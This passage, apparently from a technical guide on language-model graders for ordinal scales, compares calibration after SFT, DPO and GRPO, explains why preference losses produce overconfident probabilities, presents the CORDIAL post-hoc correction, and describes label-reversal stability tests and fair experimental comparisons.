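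A model can also avoid the ends of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) found that language models scoring a clinical scale from 0 to 5 gave too few 0s and 5s. In a trained grader, the cause may be rounded averages or a shortage of examples at the ends. Lee and colleagues' model recognised only 3.7% of the least urgent cases and rated most of the rest one level too urgent. The cause could be the scarcity of these cases, which made up only 5% of the total, or the training reward, which penalised underestimating urgency more than overestimating it.

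Their results also show why one measure of error size isn't enough. They compared the language model with XGBoost, a decision-tree method that used vital signs and other structured data but not the nurses' notes. The first column shows the results of a rule that assigns level 3 to every child.

| Measure | Always level 3 | XGBoost | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45.0% | 69.4% | 58.6% |
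| Within one level | 93.0% | 95.3% | 97.1% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0 | 0.651 | 0.535 |
| Level 1 or 2 rated 4 or 5 | 0 cases | 143 cases | 97 cases |
| Urgency overestimated | 43.7% | 14.5% | 26.6% |

The language model made fewer dangerous errors than XGBoost but raised many more false alarms. The useless rule made no dangerous errors, so a count of missed severe cases should be reported with a count of false alarms. XGBoost gave rare levels more weight in training, but only the language model had a penalty for underestimating urgency, so the comparison doesn't show that language models are safer graders.

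### Calibration after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

Two useful measures are expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC. ECE groups answers by the probability the model gave them and averages the gap between that probability and the group's accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the model gave a random correct answer a higher probability than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

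In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately with SFT, DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers and favours those with above-average rewards. None of the paper's seven tasks had ordered grades. Four had fixed labels: yes-or-no questions about a passage, news topics, commonsense questions and sentence completion. In the other three, which were school mathematics, trivia with documents and trivia without them, the model judged its own answer with "Yes" or "No".

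| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE, four label tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 | 0.165 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 | 0.022 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 | 0.139 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 | 0.120 |

SFT was much better calibrated than DPO, although their accuracy was similar. On the commonsense questions, the SFT model's least confident tenth of answers had an average probability of 0.46 and were right 46% of the time. For DPO, the figures were 0.90 and 45%. In the other nine groups, DPO's average probability rounded to 1.000, while accuracy ranged from 62% to 98%.

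DPO had mixed effects on calibration in Xie and colleagues' experiments. Compared with the starting model, it lowered ECE and made only AUROC worse, although they conclude that it degraded the reliability of the model's confidence. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning and was overconfident. SFT largely corrected that overconfidence, while DPO left most of it in place.

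The comparison isn't quite equal. All three methods drew on the same data and trained for 1,600 steps, but DPO used batches of 16 labelled examples, compared with 32 for SFT. DPO also used half the learning rate and started from the original model instead of an SFT model. The paper reports no repeated runs.

Other experiments support the main finding. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found the DPO version clearly worse calibrated than the pretrained and SFT versions. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) trained three Qwen3 models to answer commonsense questions and to sort prompts into safe and unsafe. SFT had a lower ECE than GRPO in all 12 comparisons, including those on unfamiliar datasets, while GRPO was more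 accurate in 11. But the GRPO models reasoned before answering and the SFT models didn't, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

ECE can also be low when the probabilities are uninformative. On one of those datasets, the largest GRPO model was right 94.4% of the time and had an ECE of 4.9%. A model that always gave 100% confidence would have had an ECE of 5.6% at the same accuracy. Yaldiz and colleagues therefore recommend plotting how often the model gives each level of confidence.

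SFT's advantage may be limited to short labels. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that SFT made confidence scores less useful for ranking outputs by quality in 112 of 216 translation, question-answering and mathematics settings, and more useful in 104.

### Why the losses lead to different probabilities

Suppose a model can't tell certain messages apart, and 70% of them are grade 3 and 30% are grade 2. If it gives grade 3 a probability of $p$ and grade 2 the rest, its average cross-entropy is

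$$-0.7\log p-0.3\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p=0.7$, where it is 0.61. At $p=0.99$ it is 1.39, because the loss is large on the 30% of messages the model gets wrong. SFT minimises this loss, which is the same as maximising the likelihood of the labels, so it favours the most accurate probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that, under cross-entropy, a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on that confidence alone would lower the loss.

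Now suppose DPO trains on pairs that prefer each message's true grade to the other grade. Grade 3 wins 70% of these pairs, but DPO treats the 70% as a share of preferences, not as the probability of the grade. Its optimum multiplies the reference model's odds by $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$, by the rule given earlier. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both grades equal probability, the odds are about 4,800 to 1, so grade 3 gets a probability of 0.9998. Only β = 1 would give 0.7. If every pair prefers the same grade, the optimal odds are infinite for every β, as *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes.

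Cross-entropy training can also make a model overconfident if it memorises its training labels, so calibration needs to be measured on held-out messages after either method. Overconfidence after DPO suggests a small β or too many training steps. Probabilities that are too low suggest that the soft target is too flat.

### Correcting the probabilities with CORDIAL

Some of these faults don't require retraining. CORDIAL, the method of Wang and colleagues mentioned at the start, leaves the model unchanged and learns a correction from a few labelled examples. It treats the model's probabilities like the readings of a faulty instrument. If $q(y)$ is the model's probability for grade $y$ after a temperature has softened it, and $\pi(z)$ is the smoothed frequency of grade $z$ among the labelled examples, the corrected probability is

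$$\hat p(z)=\rho\sum_y q(y)\,G(z\mid sy+d)+(1-\rho)\,\pi(z),\qquad G(z\mid c)\propto e^{-\kappa(z-c)^2}$$

The offset $d$ shifts every reading up or down, and the gain $s$ stretches or compresses the scale. κ controls how narrowly the probability is spread around the new position, and ρ controls how much weight the model gets relative to the grade frequencies. With the temperature, there are five parameters.

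Suppose a model puts all its probability on grade 2 for messages that are usually grade 3. With $d$, $s$, κ and ρ all equal to 1, the corrected probabilities of grades 0 to 4 are (0.00, 0.01, 0.21, 0.57, 0.21). The correction makes grade 3 the most likely, whereas a temperature alone never changes which grade is most likely.

A handful of labels can't determine five parameters exactly, so CORDIAL averages its predictions over 300 plausible settings of them. It also uses a version of the formula based on the model's mean grade. It combines these corrections with three standard ones: temperature scaling, vector scaling (which rescales and shifts each grade's logit separately) and ordinal regression on the logits. Corrections that predict held-back labels well get more weight.

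The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's cross-entropy on new examples, with the correction fitted to 20 or 200 labels. Dirichlet calibration is a more flexible method, with 30 parameters for five grades.

| Correction | Music reviews, 20 | Music reviews, 200 | Video transcripts, 20 | Video transcripts, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.339 | 1.339 | 5.806 | 5.806 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.693 | 0.544 | 1.682 | 1.662 |
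| Dirichlet calibration | 0.982 | 0.449 | 2.020 | 1.221 |
| Three standard methods combined | 0.519 | 0.426 | 1.383 | 1.183 |
| CORDIAL | 0.473 | 0.420 | 1.330 | 1.172 |

Across four models and four datasets, CORDIAL had the lowest cross-entropy in 76 of 80 settings with 5 to 100 labels. But combining the three standard methods gave most of the improvement. The combination needed 28 to 54 labels to match CORDIAL with 20, and its accuracy was about the same. A team that can label another 30 messages may prefer the simpler combination.

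With enough labels, the more flexible method does better. Wang and colleagues estimate how many labels it needs to overtake the simpler method by dividing the difference in the number of parameters by twice the flexible method's eventual advantage in cross-entropy. For music reviews, that is 25/(2 × 0.018), or about 700 labels. Dirichlet calibration first had a clear lead at 1,000 labels on music reviews and at 500 to 2,000 on the other datasets.

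CORDIAL's formula also preserves the order of readings. If one message's probabilities lie higher on the scale than another's, the correction keeps them in that order, unless the temperature has already reversed it. With 20 labels, Dirichlet calibration reversed some neighbouring grades in 45% to 70% of fits, while CORDIAL did so in at most 10%.

A correction may make retraining unnecessary if the model ranks messages in roughly the right order but grades them consistently too high, too low, too close to the middle or with too much confidence. But a correction can't distinguish between messages that the model gives the same probabilities. Model D answered 0 for 28 messages, six of which were grade 3 or 4. If it gave all 28 the same probabilities, a correction could set the predicted risk of serious harm to 21% for each message, but it couldn't identify the six. For the same reason, a correction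 can reduce a high ECE more easily than it can raise a low AUROC.

The practical test is to fit the correction on 50 to 100 labels and measure the errors on other messages. If the errors are acceptable, there is little reason to retrain. Wang and colleagues tested only models without task-specific training, so it's unclear how well CORDIAL works after DPO has pushed most probabilities close to 0 or 1.

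### Renaming and reordering the labels

A model may learn to write a particular digit instead of applying the grade's description. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* with ten prompted models and 200 film reviews. They numbered the levels from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), then reversed the numbers in the instructions and examples. The reversal changed the meaning of 8.5% to 19.5% of answers, depending on the model, with GPT-5.4 the lowest. Reordering the examples altered 10% to 33% of answers, and putting them after the review, or some before it and some after, altered 13.5% to 61.5%.

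Some answers change by chance when a model samples its output. At a temperature of 0.7, repeating the same prompt changed up to 16% of answers, and reversing the labels had a clearly larger effect than repetition in only six of the ten models. A stability test therefore needs a repeated run with the original prompt as a control.

Accuracy and stability often came apart. The table shows changes in percentage points from a baseline in which Qwen3-8B chose among five numbered levels.

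| Change | Accuracy | Answers that change when labels are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model that reasons first | +3.1 | +9.4 |
| Words instead of numbers | +1.3 | +59.5 |
| No description of the labels | −3.7 | +48.8 |
| Three levels instead of five | +25.0 | −16.3 |
| Two levels instead of five | +43.9 | −17.3 |

The result for words probably exaggerates the problem, because using "positive" to mean "negative" contradicts its ordinary meaning. Of the factors tested, only reducing the number of levels consistently improved both accuracy and stability. Part of the accuracy gain arises because fewer levels are easier to guess, though, and merging grades 3 and 4 would not help a team that treats them differently.

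The mildest test of a fine-tuned grader is to reorder the descriptions in the prompt while each grade keeps its number. Changed answers suggest that the model has memorised the prompt's layout, and varying the layout during training may help. The next tests are to replace the digits with letters and to reverse the numbers, so that a 4 now means harmless. If the model keeps writing the same digits after the reversal, its grades don't depend on the descriptions. That may be acceptable if the scale will never change, but the model is unlikely to follow a revised policy without retraining.

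### A fair comparison between methods

The four-way experiment proposed earlier needs the same labelled messages, starting model and test set for every method. Each run should also use the same number of labelled examples. Equal numbers of steps don't guarantee this, as the DPO batches of Xie and colleagues show. Any correction to the probabilities should apply to every method. DPO's disadvantage matters much less if a correction using 50 labels removes it.

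Equal tuning effort means the same number of trial runs, judged on the same validation messages. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) say in *SimPER* that existing preference losses have extra settings that need extensive tuning. Using default values could therefore put DPO or SimPO at a disadvantage. Tuning only the new method is just as unfair to the baseline. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) avoided this by giving the closest competing method a comparable tuning budget for each model.

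Several random seeds are necessary because single runs can differ greatly. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) describes two DPO runs on a Llama model, labelled by whether harmless or harmful prompts came first. One resulting model refused 29.5% of harmless prompts and 94.9% of harmful ones, and the other refused 74.8% and 89.3%. The study didn't control the order of the data, so the cause of the difference is unknown. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 4.1% to 9.6% with different amounts of training data, but it varied about as much between seeds.

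The team should choose the main measure before seeing any results. In the emergency department study, XGBoost has the better kappa but the language model makes fewer dangerous errors, so anyone who chose the measure afterwards could have favoured either model. A suitable rule might be to choose the model with the lowest mean absolute error among those that miss no more than 2% of severe cases and stay below a fixed rate of false alarms.

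Such a limit requires enough severe cases in the test set. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* counted severe underestimates of urgency in 150 responses from each of three chatbots. The totals were 2, 5 and 8, and the difference was not statistically significant. To show with 95% confidence that a grader misses fewer than 1% of severe messages, a team must test it on about 300 such messages with no misses.
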